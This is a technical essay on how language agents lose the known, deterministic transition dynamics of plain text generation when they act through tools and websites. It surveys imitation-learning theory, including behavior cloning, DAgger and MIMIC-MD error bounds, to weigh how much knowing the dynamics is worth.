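# Losing known dynamics when language agents act in external environments

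## What are the dynamics of text generation, and what changes when a model acts outside its own text?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language agent is a language model connected to something outside its own text, such as a search engine, a web browser, a program that runs code, a company's database, or a person in a chat. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the text the model continues from.

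In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. Every reinforcement learning problem has transition dynamics (or just dynamics), the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, after the system acts. For plain text, the rule is that the next state is the old text with one more token at the end. Nobody can write down such a rule for a web server or a customer, so the agent has to read the reply to find out what its command did. Learning from demonstrations, finishing long tasks and exploring safely all look harder when the rule is unknown. It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the rule, because several other conveniences of plain text disappear at the same time.

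### States, actions and the rule between them

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). In a maze drawn on squared paper, for example, the state is the square where the walker stands, and the action is a step north, south, east or west. The policy is the probability that the walker chooses each direction in each square. The transition dynamics determine the next square from the current square and the chosen direction. If the floor is slippery, they give probabilities for the next square, since a step east may end one square to the south. The reward is a number that measures success, such as 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. "Markov" means that, given the current square and the chosen direction, the route the walker took to get there doesn't affect what happens next.

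One complete run is a trajectory, or rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. The probability of a trajectory is a product in which two kinds of factor alternate:

p(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and ρ is the probability of the starting state. The factors π are the policy and the factors T are the dynamics. Training can change the policy but not the dynamics.

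### Text generation in these terms

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, fill in these parts for a language model. The state is the text so far, prompt included. The action is the next token. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the text so far. The transition is concatenation:

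T(s, a) = [s, a]

One token in the vocabulary is a marker that ends the text. Once a state contains that marker, further actions leave it unchanged.

Their worked example starts from the prompt "The color of the sky" and takes three actions with the end marker added. The policy probabilities below are invented for illustration, but the probabilities in the last column are not.

| Step | State | Action | Probability of the action (π) | Probability of the next state, given the action (T) |
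|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The color of the sky | is | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | The color of the sky is | blue | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | The color of the sky is blue | end marker | 0.8 | 1 |

The probability of the whole response is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Every T equals 1, so the product depends only on the model's own probabilities. The same holds for responses that the model never writes. If "green" replaces "blue", we know without running anything that the state after step 2 is "The color of the sky is green".

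For this reason, the opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) describes a language model as a degenerate case of a world model, a predictor of how an environment evolves. The transition is a trivial append, and everything interesting is in the policy. That seems right, but knowing the dynamics is little help here, even for finding good text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists "No environment stochasticity" among the features of text generation, puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token continuations. The model can compute exactly what text each one produces, but it still has to choose among them.

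Text generation can also be described more coarsely. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training methods, distinguishes a token-level MDP, in which each token is an action, from a response-level MDP, in which the whole response is a single action. At the response level, a single-turn exchange has essentially no dynamics, because the episode ends once the model responds to the prompt.

### The claim that the dynamics are known

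Hao Sun (2023) applied this point to learning in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*: "the dynamics model in response generation is known." Sun was writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned raw language models into assistants. In RLHF, people compare a language model's responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

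The comparisons form a fixed dataset, which normally puts a learner at a serious disadvantage because it can't find out what would have happened had it acted differently. A robot that learns from recordings of another robot never sees where its own, slightly different movement would have left the arm. Sun argues that this problem largely disappears for text, because the model can write its own continuation of any prompt in the dataset, and the states it passes through are just the text it has written. Sun therefore classes RLHF as online learning that uses offline data, and considers this one reason RLHF can do better than plain imitation of human-written answers.

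We can know the dynamics of text generation without knowing whether the resulting text is good. Sun and van der Schaar center their review on this point. In text generation, the transition is "deterministic and known," but the reward is missing, and someone has to build one from human data. The known transition specifies what text results from adding each token, not whether that text is true or whether anyone likes it. When a model writes "the table has been deleted," the effect on its text is exactly known, but writing the sentence doesn't delete a table.

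The claim applies only to generating a single response. In an ordinary chat, the model cannot work out beforehand what the user's next message will add to the text, so a conversation of several turns has unknown dynamics even without tools.

Sun and van der Schaar list standard tasks by whether the dynamics are known. They put reasoning problems, RLHF and board games under "Known", and Atari games, Dota 2, StarCraft, robotic manipulation and locomotion under "Unknown". But Levine's *Optimal Control and Planning*, a set of lecture slides for a course on deep reinforcement learning, gives Atari games as an example of cases in which "we do know the dynamics". Both classifications are defensible, because they assume different access to the same game. An Atari game is a short program, and anyone with the emulator can put it into any state and see what any button does. The usual learning algorithm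 gets only the screen and the joystick.

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) classifies access to an environment's dynamics in two ways. The first is by which states a learner can query. With reversible, or settable, access, it can query any state any number of times. With irreversible access, it must continue from the state its last action led to or, at best, restart the episode. The second is by what a query returns, which may be every possible next state with its probability or only a single sample. Value iteration, a classical planning method, needs reversible access and full probabilities. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use to try out continuations from the current position, needs reversible access but only samples. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, needs neither reversible access nor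 full probabilities. The paper reserves the word "model" for reversible access of either kind.

A slightly narrower definition suits language agents better. Here, dynamics are known if the learner can compute them for any state and action without trying the action. *AI Planning* (2024), a survey, makes a similar distinction between "analytic" access, in which the agent has the transition function itself, and "generative" access, in which it can only draw samples from a simulator. Appending tokens to text easily meets the stricter standard of analytic access, but almost nothing an agent acts on outside its own text does.

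### When the reply comes from outside

Connect the model to a tool, and the state acquires a part that is not text. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, write this out. There is a history h, made of tokens, which the model reads in full. There is also a latent state z, which belongs to the environment and which the model learns about only through interaction. (They add a label for whichever environment is active at the moment.) Leaving out the bookkeeping, one exchange looks like this:

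(o, z′) ← step(h, z, a)

h′ = h ⊕ a ⊕ o

The environment takes the action a, returns an observation o and moves from state z to z′. The new history is the old history with the action and the observation appended, where ⊕ denotes concatenation. The rule from plain text still applies, but it no longer describes the full dynamics, because the observation comes from a process that the model doesn't run.

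The observation depends on the hidden state z, which the action may have changed. In one of the tasks that Yue and colleagues use, a model has to sort numbers it cannot read. It can compare two items, which returns a line of text without moving them, or swap two items, which changes the hidden order. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, makes the same distinction in its definitions. Text actions leave the environment unchanged, while tool actions either query it or modify it. Most real tools allow both queries and modifications through the same interface, and the command doesn't always show which one it is, since a web request that looks like a lookup may reserve a seat.

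Even ordinary tools can have hidden state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a theoretical paper on tool use, models a tool as an oracle with a memory, whose contents determine how commands map to observations. The same command can therefore return different results when the memory differs. For example, the output of `ls` depends on the current directory. The agent's history can also become outdated. If an agent lists a directory and then deletes one of the files, the old listing stays in its context unchanged, even though it no longer matches the directory.

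The technical name for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, give the standard account for language agents: the agent has access neither to the latent state nor to the dynamics, and it uses the record of its past actions and observations as a stand-in for both. What it would like to have is the probability of each reply given the history and the command,

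P(o | h, a) = Σ P(z | h) × P(o | z, a), summed over all hidden states z.

The formula contains two unknowns. P(o | z, a) describes how the tool behaves, such as what a command does to a directory with certain files in it. P(z | h) is a guess about which files are there. An agent may be good at predicting one and bad at predicting the other. For example, a programmer who knows a shell thoroughly still can't say what `ls` will print on a stranger's laptop, because they don't know which files are on it.

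A complete transcript is also not necessarily the best substitute for the hidden state. Jiang and colleagues trained models to estimate their progress on a task and to keep only selected parts of the record. Across eight environments, the models completed 81.0% of tasks, which the paper reports as 23.9% better than earlier systems that read the full history and used the same training trajectories. The new training procedure also replaced unhelpful actions in the demonstrations with helpful ones, so the gain can't be attributed to the shorter record alone.

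### Tokens and turns

An agent's command consists of many tokens, and nothing outside the text changes while the model writes them. In *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), a shopping agent types "search[queen-sized bed, black]". After "search" and the opening bracket, the next state is still the old text plus a token, as in the example about the sky. The search engine responds only when the command is complete. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe the same arrangement for other agents.

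This gives two descriptions of the same run, and Zhou and colleagues nest one inside the other. At the turn level, a state is the interaction so far, an action is a complete command, and the dynamics are the web engine's reaction. At the token level, inside a single turn, a state is that interaction plus the part of the command already written, an action is one token, and the dynamics are concatenation. Multiply everything together and the probability of a run becomes, for each turn,

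[π(token 1) × π(token 2) × … × π(last token)] × P(o | h, a).

The model can compute everything in the square brackets, but it can only sample the last factor, by sending the command. In a task of 30 turns with 400 tokens per command, the model chooses 12,000 tokens and goes through 30 transitions it could not have computed. Statements about "long horizons" therefore need to specify a unit, such as tokens or unknown transitions. A proof of 12,000 tokens and a booking that takes 30 web requests may be equally long in tokens, but the proof contains no unknown transitions.

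The unknown factor doesn't prevent reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights by differentiating the logarithm of the product above, and P(o | h, a) drops out of the derivative because it doesn't contain the weights. Training therefore doesn't require the probability of a reply, but it does require a great many replies, each from an actual call. Zhou and colleagues use the nesting to reduce the number of calls. Only their turn-level learner interacts with the environment, while the token-level learner trains "in silico" against the turn-level learner's estimates. They report that their method needed about a hundredth of the interaction data that existing on-policy methods used, and they give the slowness and expense of web servers and human partners as a motive for the design.

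Where a turn ends depends partly on how the system is built. Usually, the model writes a whole block of tool instructions, which a parser then extracts from the text and executes. Yue and colleagues object that the model gets no feedback while writing the block. In their alternative, an action such as pressing one calculator button goes directly to the environment. Shorter turns mean more unknown transitions, but each is smaller, and there is an earlier chance to notice errors.

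### Six properties that plain text has together

"The model knows the dynamics" is often shorthand for several advantages at once. Text generation has at least six, and they are logically independent.

In text generation, the rule that determines the next state is known in advance, so the learner can compute that state without trying the action. The rule is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The state is fully observed as long as everything fits in the context. Sampling requires only the model's own computation. The process is resettable, since a model can return to any earlier prefix by deleting the tokens after it. Bad drafts change nothing outside the text, no matter how many the model writes.

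Textbook examples show that an environment can have some of these properties without others. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, defines a known environment as one in which the outcomes of all actions are given, or their probabilities if chance is involved. A slippery maze with published odds is therefore known but not deterministic. Alex's Notes, another summary of the book, adds solitaire, where the rules are known but most of the cards are face down, and a new computer game, where the whole map is on the screen but the player doesn't know what the buttons do. TextWorld, a family of text adventures, is closer to the environments language agents act in. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* treats its transitions as deterministic, but a player who types "go south" sees a sentence about a garden, not the state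 of the world.

The literature on agents sometimes blurs the distinction between random and unknown dynamics. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts an environment as nondeterministic if it is either truly random or has a transition function that is too hard to obtain or model, as with the open web. This convention is workable for benchmark designers, but it obscures a difference that matters to a learner. Repeating an action in the same state helps average out randomness, but it reveals nothing new if the system is deterministic.

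The table compares text generation with five environments in which developers commonly place agents. "Simulated user" means a second language model that plays the customer. The entries describe typical setups, and several can change depending on how carefully an engineer builds the environment.

| Environment | Rule known in advance | Deterministic | Fully observed | Free to sample | Resettable | No outside effects |
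|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the model's own computation | Yes, to any prefix | Yes |
| Python interpreter in a container | In part: the language is public, most outputs need a run | Mostly; clocks, random numbers and parallel processes interfere | No; files and packages stay hidden until the agent looks | Nearly | Yes, from a saved image | Yes, if the network is closed |
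| Resettable copy of a website | No | Mostly | No; the agent sees a page, not the server | Cheap but slower than text | Yes | Yes |
| Live website | No | No; content and pop-ups change | No | No; slow and often limited by the site | No | No; orders and messages are real |
| Simulated user | No | No, unless the random seed stays fixed | No; the user's goals are hidden | No; each reply costs a second model's computation | Yes, by restoring the conversation | Yes |
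| Production database | In part: the query language is public, contents and triggers are not | Not in effect; other users write at the same time | No; the agent sees query results | Queries are cheap, mistakes are not | Only in part, through rollbacks and backups | No |

The column for full observation reads "No" in every row but the first. Even in the container, the most favorable environment here, the agent can't see most of the contents. Li and colleagues note that in WebArena, a suite of working copies of websites, the agent sees only the tab in focus or a limited part of the page and has to infer the rest from its history. Like plain text, containers and copied websites can be reset, and actions in them are harmless. Live sites and production databases lack both properties. Moving an agent from a copied website to a live one therefore changes at least three columns but not the first.

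### Why a deterministic program still counts as unknown

It may seem odd to call a Python interpreter unknown, because the language is publicly documented and the same program with the same inputs gives the same output. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) defines the tool as a deterministic function in its formal model of a tool-using agent. The agent calls the function, and generation resumes from the result.

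Even when a program is deterministic, whether its dynamics are known depends on the agent. For example, a one-line script that adds up the squares of the whole numbers below 1,000 returns 332,833,500. An agent that remembers the formula for sums of squares can work this out without an interpreter, so it knows the dynamics of that line. If the script adds up a cryptographic hash of each number instead, the answer is still fixed, but no shortcut is available, and the practical way to learn the output is to run the script. Most code that agents write lies between these two cases, so how much of it has known dynamics depends on the model's skill. How well current models can predict replies without sending the command is an empirical question.

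An agent can't predict the output of a script that counts the lines in a file called `orders.csv` without looking at the file, even if it is good at mental arithmetic and knows every rule of Python and the operating system. It lacks P(z | h), the information about the hidden state. A solitaire player can't see the hidden cards either, but knows that the deck was shuffled and can compute the odds, whereas the agent has no known odds for the contents of a stranger's disk.

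(There is a reply to this, which is that the agent could assume some distribution over files and compute with that. It could, and good agents presumably do something of the kind. But the distribution would then be the agent's own guess, open to correction by every file it opens. The append rule never needs correcting.)

### What a resettable sandbox gives back

A sandbox is an isolated copy of an environment where an agent can act without damaging the original. In Terminal-Bench, which Li and colleagues describe, agents work on long tasks in containers, which are self-contained computer systems that run as software on another machine. If the container takes a snapshot before every command, the agent or its trainer can return to any earlier point, try a different command, and compare the results. Moerland and colleagues call this reversible access with samples, which is enough for Monte Carlo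 tree search, and by their definition the sandbox is a model. The agent still can't compute the environment's reply to a command in advance, but it can see the reply and then undo the command, which is nearly as good for many purposes.

Reset and determinism are separate properties, but they are more useful together. In a deterministic environment, an agent can return to an earlier state even if the sandbox can only restart from the beginning. If the agent wants a second try at turn 15, it restarts, repeats its first 14 commands, and receives the same 14 replies, which brings it to the same state after 14 extra calls. This doesn't work with a simulated user who answers a little differently each time, because the conversation has already diverged by turn 3.

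*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) examines how much learning depends on resets, using control problems in which the experimenters can tune how hard it is to escape from a trap. As escape became harder, every method that had to learn without resets ended up stuck, including methods designed for safety or for learning to undo mistakes, while ordinary learners with resets kept learning steadily. The methods without resets never got stuck on versions of the tasks with identical geometry but a reversible trap, so the shape of the problem is unlikely to explain the failures. However, the tasks involve physical motion, and agents can get stuck and recover in different ways in a shell or on a website. The result therefore supports the direction of the effect for language agents but provides little evidence about its size.

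A sandbox leaves some problems unsolved. Each sample takes time, which adds up over the many thousands of runs that training requires. A snapshot lets the agent return to a state but doesn't reveal what is hidden in it. Most importantly, the agent experiences the dynamics of the copy, which may differ from those of the real environment. A copied shop, for example, never rejects an order or runs out of stock unless someone programs it to. Li and colleagues explain that developers build copies anyway because real environments are expensive and risky to practice in, and failures there have far worse consequences because nobody can reproduce the exact conditions.

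### Imitating a teacher, and practicing alone

Most language agents are first trained by behavior cloning, which is supervised training on the recorded actions of a teacher, either a person or a stronger model. Given a state that the teacher visited, the model learns to assign a high probability to the action the teacher took there. For language models, this procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

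The weakness of the method is covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the recordings and the states the student reaches by its own actions. If the student makes a mistake the teacher never made, it ends up in a state the recordings don't cover, where it may well make another. The standard remedy is on-policy data, trajectories that the student produces itself and that are evaluated by a teacher or a reward. Theorists can bound how much this helps.

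For plain text, a model produces the states in on-policy data just by generating, which is why Sun could treat a fixed set of human comparisons as material for online learning. An agent also has to call the environment once per turn to get them. Recordings can't replace these calls. Mind2Web, which Li and colleagues use as an example of an offline environment, consists of saved snapshots of real websites and the actions people took on them. A model can read each page and predict the next click, and a scorer can compare that prediction with the person's click. But if the model clicks on a different link, the dataset doesn't contain the page that would follow.

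## How much is knowing the dynamics worth to an imitator, in theory?

A student trained by behavior cloning has seen only the states its teacher visited, so the reward lost to a mistake depends on what the student does in the unfamiliar state that follows. Theorists define the student's loss as the teacher's expected total reward minus the student's. They usually limit the reward for each step to between 0 and 1, so the loss on a task of H steps is at most H. A step is one action, which may be a token or a whole command.

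### How one mistake can cost the rest of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound. Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, and the student takes a different one with probability ε per step in the states the teacher visits. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the student completely lost, and it earns nothing from then on. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs the student that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

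loss = H × ε + (H − 1) × ε(1 − ε) + … + 1 × ε(1 − ε)^(H−1) ≤ ε × H(H + 1)/2

Ignoring constants, the loss is at most about εH². For example, a student that errs once in a thousand steps loses about 4.9 of the 100 points available in a 100-step task. In a 200-step task it loses about 18.8, nearly four times as much. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

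### DAgger and its assumptions

A student could avoid getting lost by practicing in the states its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The student runs its current policy in the environment, and the teacher labels every state the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The student adds these labels to the data from earlier rounds, trains on all of it, and runs again. Over many rounds, the data comes to include the student's typical mistakes and the actions the teacher would take to recover from them.

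If the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the steps in its own runs, DAgger's guarantee limits the loss over an H-step task to μHε. The factor μ is the most points a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. If μ is 2, a student that errs once in a thousand steps loses at most 0.2 points in a 100-step task and 0.4 in a 200-step task.

This linear bound requires an environment for the student to act in and a teacher who will answer questions about any state the student reaches. The student's error rate also has to be low in the states it visits itself, which is harder than being accurate in the teacher's states because the states the student visits change whenever its policy does. Finally, μ has to be small, because if one wrong action can forfeit the rest of the task, μ is as large as H and the bound is H²ε again.

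### What the dynamics add on their own

Neither bound gives the number of demonstrations a student needs to reach a given error rate. Ross and Bagnell illustrated theirs with an environment that a student can master by behavior cloning after a single demonstration. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) therefore asked how small the loss can be with N demonstrations and any algorithm. They compared three students. The first has only the demonstrations. The second instead acts for N episodes and can query the teacher in every state it reaches. The third has the demonstrations and also knows the transition dynamics exactly.

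The setting is tabular, meaning the environment has a finite number of states, |S|, and the student learns about each one separately. The teacher's rule may also change from step to step, so the student can't infer what the teacher does in a state at step 4 from what it does there at step 3.

With recordings alone, the student copies the teacher in states that appear in the recordings and guesses elsewhere. If the teacher is in a particular state at step t with probability p, that state is absent from all N recordings at that step with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that it is absent and a new run visits it is p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than 1/N. Summing over all states gives an error rate ε of at most |S|/N, and substituting this into the classical bound gives a loss of about |S|H²/N.

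No algorithm can do better in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment in which any action other than the teacher's leads to a dead end with no reward and no exit. After a correct action, the environment randomly draws the next state, usually one common state but sometimes one of many rare ones, each with probability 1/(N + 1). At every step, the student therefore has a chance of about |S|/N of meeting a state that its recordings don't cover. Its probability of having reached the dead end by step t is about |S|t/N, and summing these probabilities over H steps again gives about |S|H²/N.

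Querying the teacher doesn't help in this environment. A student that deviates from the teacher's action lands in the dead end, where the teacher's answers teach it nothing useful. The student learns most by following the teacher's advice at every step, which produces N ordinary demonstrations, so in the worst case DAgger is no better than behavior cloning.

Knowing the dynamics does help. For a deterministic teacher, the loss falls to the smaller of |S|H^(3/2)/N and H√(|S|/N).

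### How MIMIC-MD uses the dynamics

The MIMIC-MD algorithm (MD stands for "minimum distance") achieves this. It uses the transition dynamics to decide what to do in states where the student has never seen the teacher act.

1. The student splits the recordings at random into two halves.
2. It commits to copying the teacher in every state and at every step that the first half covers. Many candidate policies satisfy this condition, and they differ only in what they do elsewhere.
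3. For each candidate, the student computes the probability of leaving the first half's coverage at some point and then being in state s and taking action a at step t. It does this by multiplying policy and transition probabilities along the possible paths, without acting in the environment.
4. It estimates the same probabilities for the teacher by counting runs in the second half. It can't compute them, because it doesn't know what the teacher does in uncovered states.
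5. It chooses the candidate whose probabilities are closest to the teacher's, adding up the differences over all states, actions and steps.

Suppose a student driver reaches an intersection that the first half of the recordings doesn't cover. In the second half, most runs that strayed from the covered route were back on the main road two steps later. The student can tell from a map that only the left turn leads to the main road, so they turn left and go back to copying the recordings. Without the map, they would have no reason to prefer either turn.

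The exponent is 3/2 because the student has little to estimate. The teacher strays outside the first half's coverage with probability at most about |S|H/N. Estimating how this probability is spread over |S| states from about N runs gives an error of about √(|S| × (|S|H/N) / N), or |S|√H/N, at each step. Over H steps, the error adds up to |S|H^(3/2)/N. If recordings are so scarce that the teacher almost always strays, the probability is close to 1 and the same calculation gives H√(|S|/N).

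Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that this dependence on the horizon is the best possible. In environments with three or more states, every algorithm that knows the dynamics has a worst-case loss of at least about H^(3/2)/N. Ignoring constants, knowing the dynamics therefore reduces the loss from H²/N to H^(3/2)/N, a factor of √H, which is 10 at H = 100 and about 5.5 for a task of 30 turns, with each turn as one step.

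The gain can be much larger if the student also knows that the teacher is optimal. For environments with three states and a reward only at the end, the same paper gives an algorithm whose loss is about 1/N, regardless of the horizon. Knowing that the teacher is optimal doesn't improve the worst case when the dynamics are unknown.

But even perfect knowledge of the dynamics doesn't reveal what the teacher would do. In one of the environments from the 2020 paper, no action changes the state, so the student spends the whole task where it starts. If the recordings don't include that state, the student can perfectly predict which state follows each action and still not know which action earns a reward.

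The proof also covers only deterministic teachers. For a teacher that chooses at random among several actions, the 2020 paper has no better guarantee with known dynamics than without them. A better one may exist, because the paper's lower bound for such teachers is only |S|H/N. This limitation matters for language models, which usually sample their tokens.

### When the teacher could recover from the mistake

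The dead end makes the worst case very harsh. A driver who drifts out of the lane can usually steer back, and DAgger often beats behavior cloning in practice. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an assumption called μ-recoverability, which limits the μ in DAgger's bound. Under this assumption, a teacher that took one wrong action anywhere and then behaved normally would lose at most μ.

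Under this assumption, a student that can act in the environment and query the teacher achieves a loss of about μ|S|H/N, which grows only linearly with the horizon H. A student with only recordings still faces a loss of |S|H²/N in the worst case, even if μ is as low as 1. The teacher loses little from a mistake because it knows how to recover, but the recordings may not show how.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates the difference with three small environments, each with one zero-loss state and a loss of 1 per step in every other state. The teacher takes one action in the zero-loss state and a different action everywhere else. If the demonstrations never leave the zero-loss state, the student can't learn the second action from them. Behavior cloning can therefore have a quadratic loss even when the second action would return the student to the zero-loss state in one step.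 If returning takes k steps, DAgger's loss grows as kHε. If returning is impossible, every method can have a loss of about H²ε.

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for students that get feedback on their own runs. When one mistake can ruin a large part of the task, an error rate of κ in a single state can still produce a loss proportional to κH². To keep the loss linear in H, the student would have to reduce its error rate in proportion to 1/H as tasks get longer.

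The table compares these scalings for an environment with 50 states and a 100-step task, where the largest possible loss is 100. The figures omit constants, so comparisons between rows are rough.

| What the student has | Scaling of the loss | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | \|S\|H²/N | 100 (the maximum) | 50 | 5 |
| Queries to the teacher, worst case | \|S\|H²/N | 100 (the maximum) | 50 | 5 |
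| Recordings and known dynamics | Smaller of \|S\|H^(3/2)/N and H√(\|S\|/N) | 22 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Queries to the teacher, μ = 2 | μ\|S\|H/N | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

When mistakes are recoverable, an imitator that can query the expert has a better guarantee than one that is given the dynamics but can't query. This comparison slightly favors querying, because the guarantee for MIMIC-MD, which uses the known dynamics, also holds when mistakes are irrecoverable.

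Recoverability also affects which parts of the dynamics are worth learning. In *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), a student learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to imitate a teacher in simulated control tasks. The paper's method, RECON, collects data in states from which the student's policy can probably return to the teacher's path. A variant that collected data wherever the model was most uncertain learned about as well early on but did worse later, most clearly in a running task and a maze. This fits the theory, since MIMIC-MD also uses the dynamics to return to states where the student knows what to do. However, these tasks involve physical motion, and the student's model of the dynamics is only approximate.

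### What the DAgger bound implies about known dynamics

Sun argued for the value of known dynamics from the two classical bounds. Behavior cloning's bound grows with H², while DAgger's grows with H, and Sun concluded that access to a dynamics model is "essential in controlling the error bound". Sun used this conclusion to explain why RLHF can do better than plain imitation.

The comparison changes two things at once, because DAgger also needs a teacher who can answer questions. Sun mentions this requirement in a remark but leaves it out of the conclusion. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, a student with access to both the environment and the teacher does no better than behavior cloning.

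DAgger doesn't need known dynamics. The student only has to run its policy and see where it ends up, which it can do on a website whose code it has never seen. Sun's version of the bound counts mistakes rather than lost reward. A student that errs on a fraction ε of the steps in its own runs makes Hε mistakes in H steps, but converting those mistakes into lost reward requires μ.

MIMIC-MD is a better test because the student keeps the same recordings and gains only knowledge of the dynamics. The result supports Sun's view that knowing the dynamics can reduce compounding errors. But the proven improvement is a factor of √H, smaller than the factor of H that the comparison with DAgger suggests, and the proof applies to deterministic teachers in tabular environments.

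### When longer tasks cost nothing extra

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged the idea that behavior cloning has to get worse as the horizon grows. Their result concerns log loss, the usual training objective for language models, in which the student maximizes the total log probability of the teacher's actions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate and build on this result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

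As in policy-gradient training, the transition factors in a trajectory's probability do not depend on the student's policy. The policy that maximizes the log probability of the recorded actions therefore also maximizes the probability of the whole recorded trajectories. The student can choose this policy without knowing the dynamics.

Suppose the student chooses among M policies and the teacher is one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result guarantees that

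(distance between the student's and the teacher's trajectories)² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / N

The distance is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and 1, the student's loss can't exceed this distance. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.06. H doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for a 10-step task as for a 10,000-step task.

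This is consistent with the |S|H²/N bound, which rests on different assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a reward of 1 at every step, so the total can reach H. Dividing by H to put both results on the same scale removes one factor of H. The other factor comes from letting the teacher's rule change at every step. The student then has to learn H separate tables, and the number of candidate policies M grows exponentially with H. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so it doesn't have to learn a separate rule for each step.

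*On the Value of Interaction* shows how sharing a rule across steps affects an imitator's loss when the teacher scores each action with a weighted sum of d features. If the weights can change at every step, the loss of behavior cloning grows as dH²/N, up to logarithmic factors. If the weights stay the same, an algorithm that learns from the same recordings achieves a loss of dH/N. On a scale where the total reward is at most 1, this is d/N, which does not depend on the horizon. A recording twice as long contains twice as many examples of the same rule, so the per-step error rate ε falls as tasks get longer. The classical bound εH² still holds, but treating ε as constant while H grows is misleading.

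Many agent tasks meet the condition on total reward, since the agent either passes or fails at the end. The guarantee also applies to any transition dynamics, known or unknown. If its assumptions hold, an agent that calls tools has no horizon penalty for known dynamics to remove. (For a network with billions of weights, the formula is far too loose to predict an actual loss. What matters here is the absence of H.)

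### When the student can't represent the teacher

The guarantee depends heavily on the teacher being one of the policies the student could learn. Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where it isn't, which statisticians call misspecification. This can happen when a small model imitates a large one, or when the teacher acts on information the student doesn't have. For example, a support agent recording demonstrations may act on a memory of a customer from last week that isn't in the transcript.

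In this situation, even the best policy available to the student differs from the teacher by some amount. The researchers asked how much worse the policy chosen by training can be. They define an approximation factor, C, such that with unlimited data

(student's distance from the teacher)² ≤ C × (best available policy's distance)²

For behavior cloning with log loss, C grows in proportion to H, even when every candidate policy gives a reasonable probability to each of the teacher's actions. C can be infinite when some candidates give almost no probability to an action the teacher takes. Suppose the best available policy is at a distance of 0.01 from the teacher, so it loses at most 1% of the total reward. With C = 100, training may choose a policy at a distance of 0.1, which could lose up to 10% under the guarantee.

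The paper gives practical modifications that keep C roughly proportional to H in more cases. The researchers also prove that C grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case for any method that fits the student one step at a time. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier, and it also applies to some interactive imitation methods.

In this proof, the environment is text generation, and the learner knows both the environment and the teacher's policy completely but is limited in how it can use them. Knowing the dynamics therefore doesn't prevent this kind of error growth. It also isn't necessary for preventing it, because an estimator that compares candidate policies on whole trajectories keeps C constant using only recordings. The transition factors cancel when the learner divides one policy's trajectory probability by another's. But this estimator requires an optimization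 that is impractical for large models, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do nearly as well, even for a simple class of text models.

The barrier may be less severe for real language models than it sounds. In the proof, the best available policy is at a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the teacher, so the error is tiny even when multiplied by H. The policies in the proof also share no parameters across steps, whereas language models do. Still, the result makes misspecification a plausible cause of compounding errors, whether or not the dynamics are known. Misspecification may be more common for agents than for plain text models, because teachers in outside environments are more likely to have seen something that the transcript leaves out.

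### From tables to text

The tabular bounds grow with the number of states, and for a language model, almost every text history is a new state. No dataset comes close to covering them, so |S|H²/N is far above the maximum loss of H and therefore uninformative. A student that treated every history separately would have to guess almost everywhere. Language models do much better because they generalize from similar histories, which the tabular theory does not allow for.

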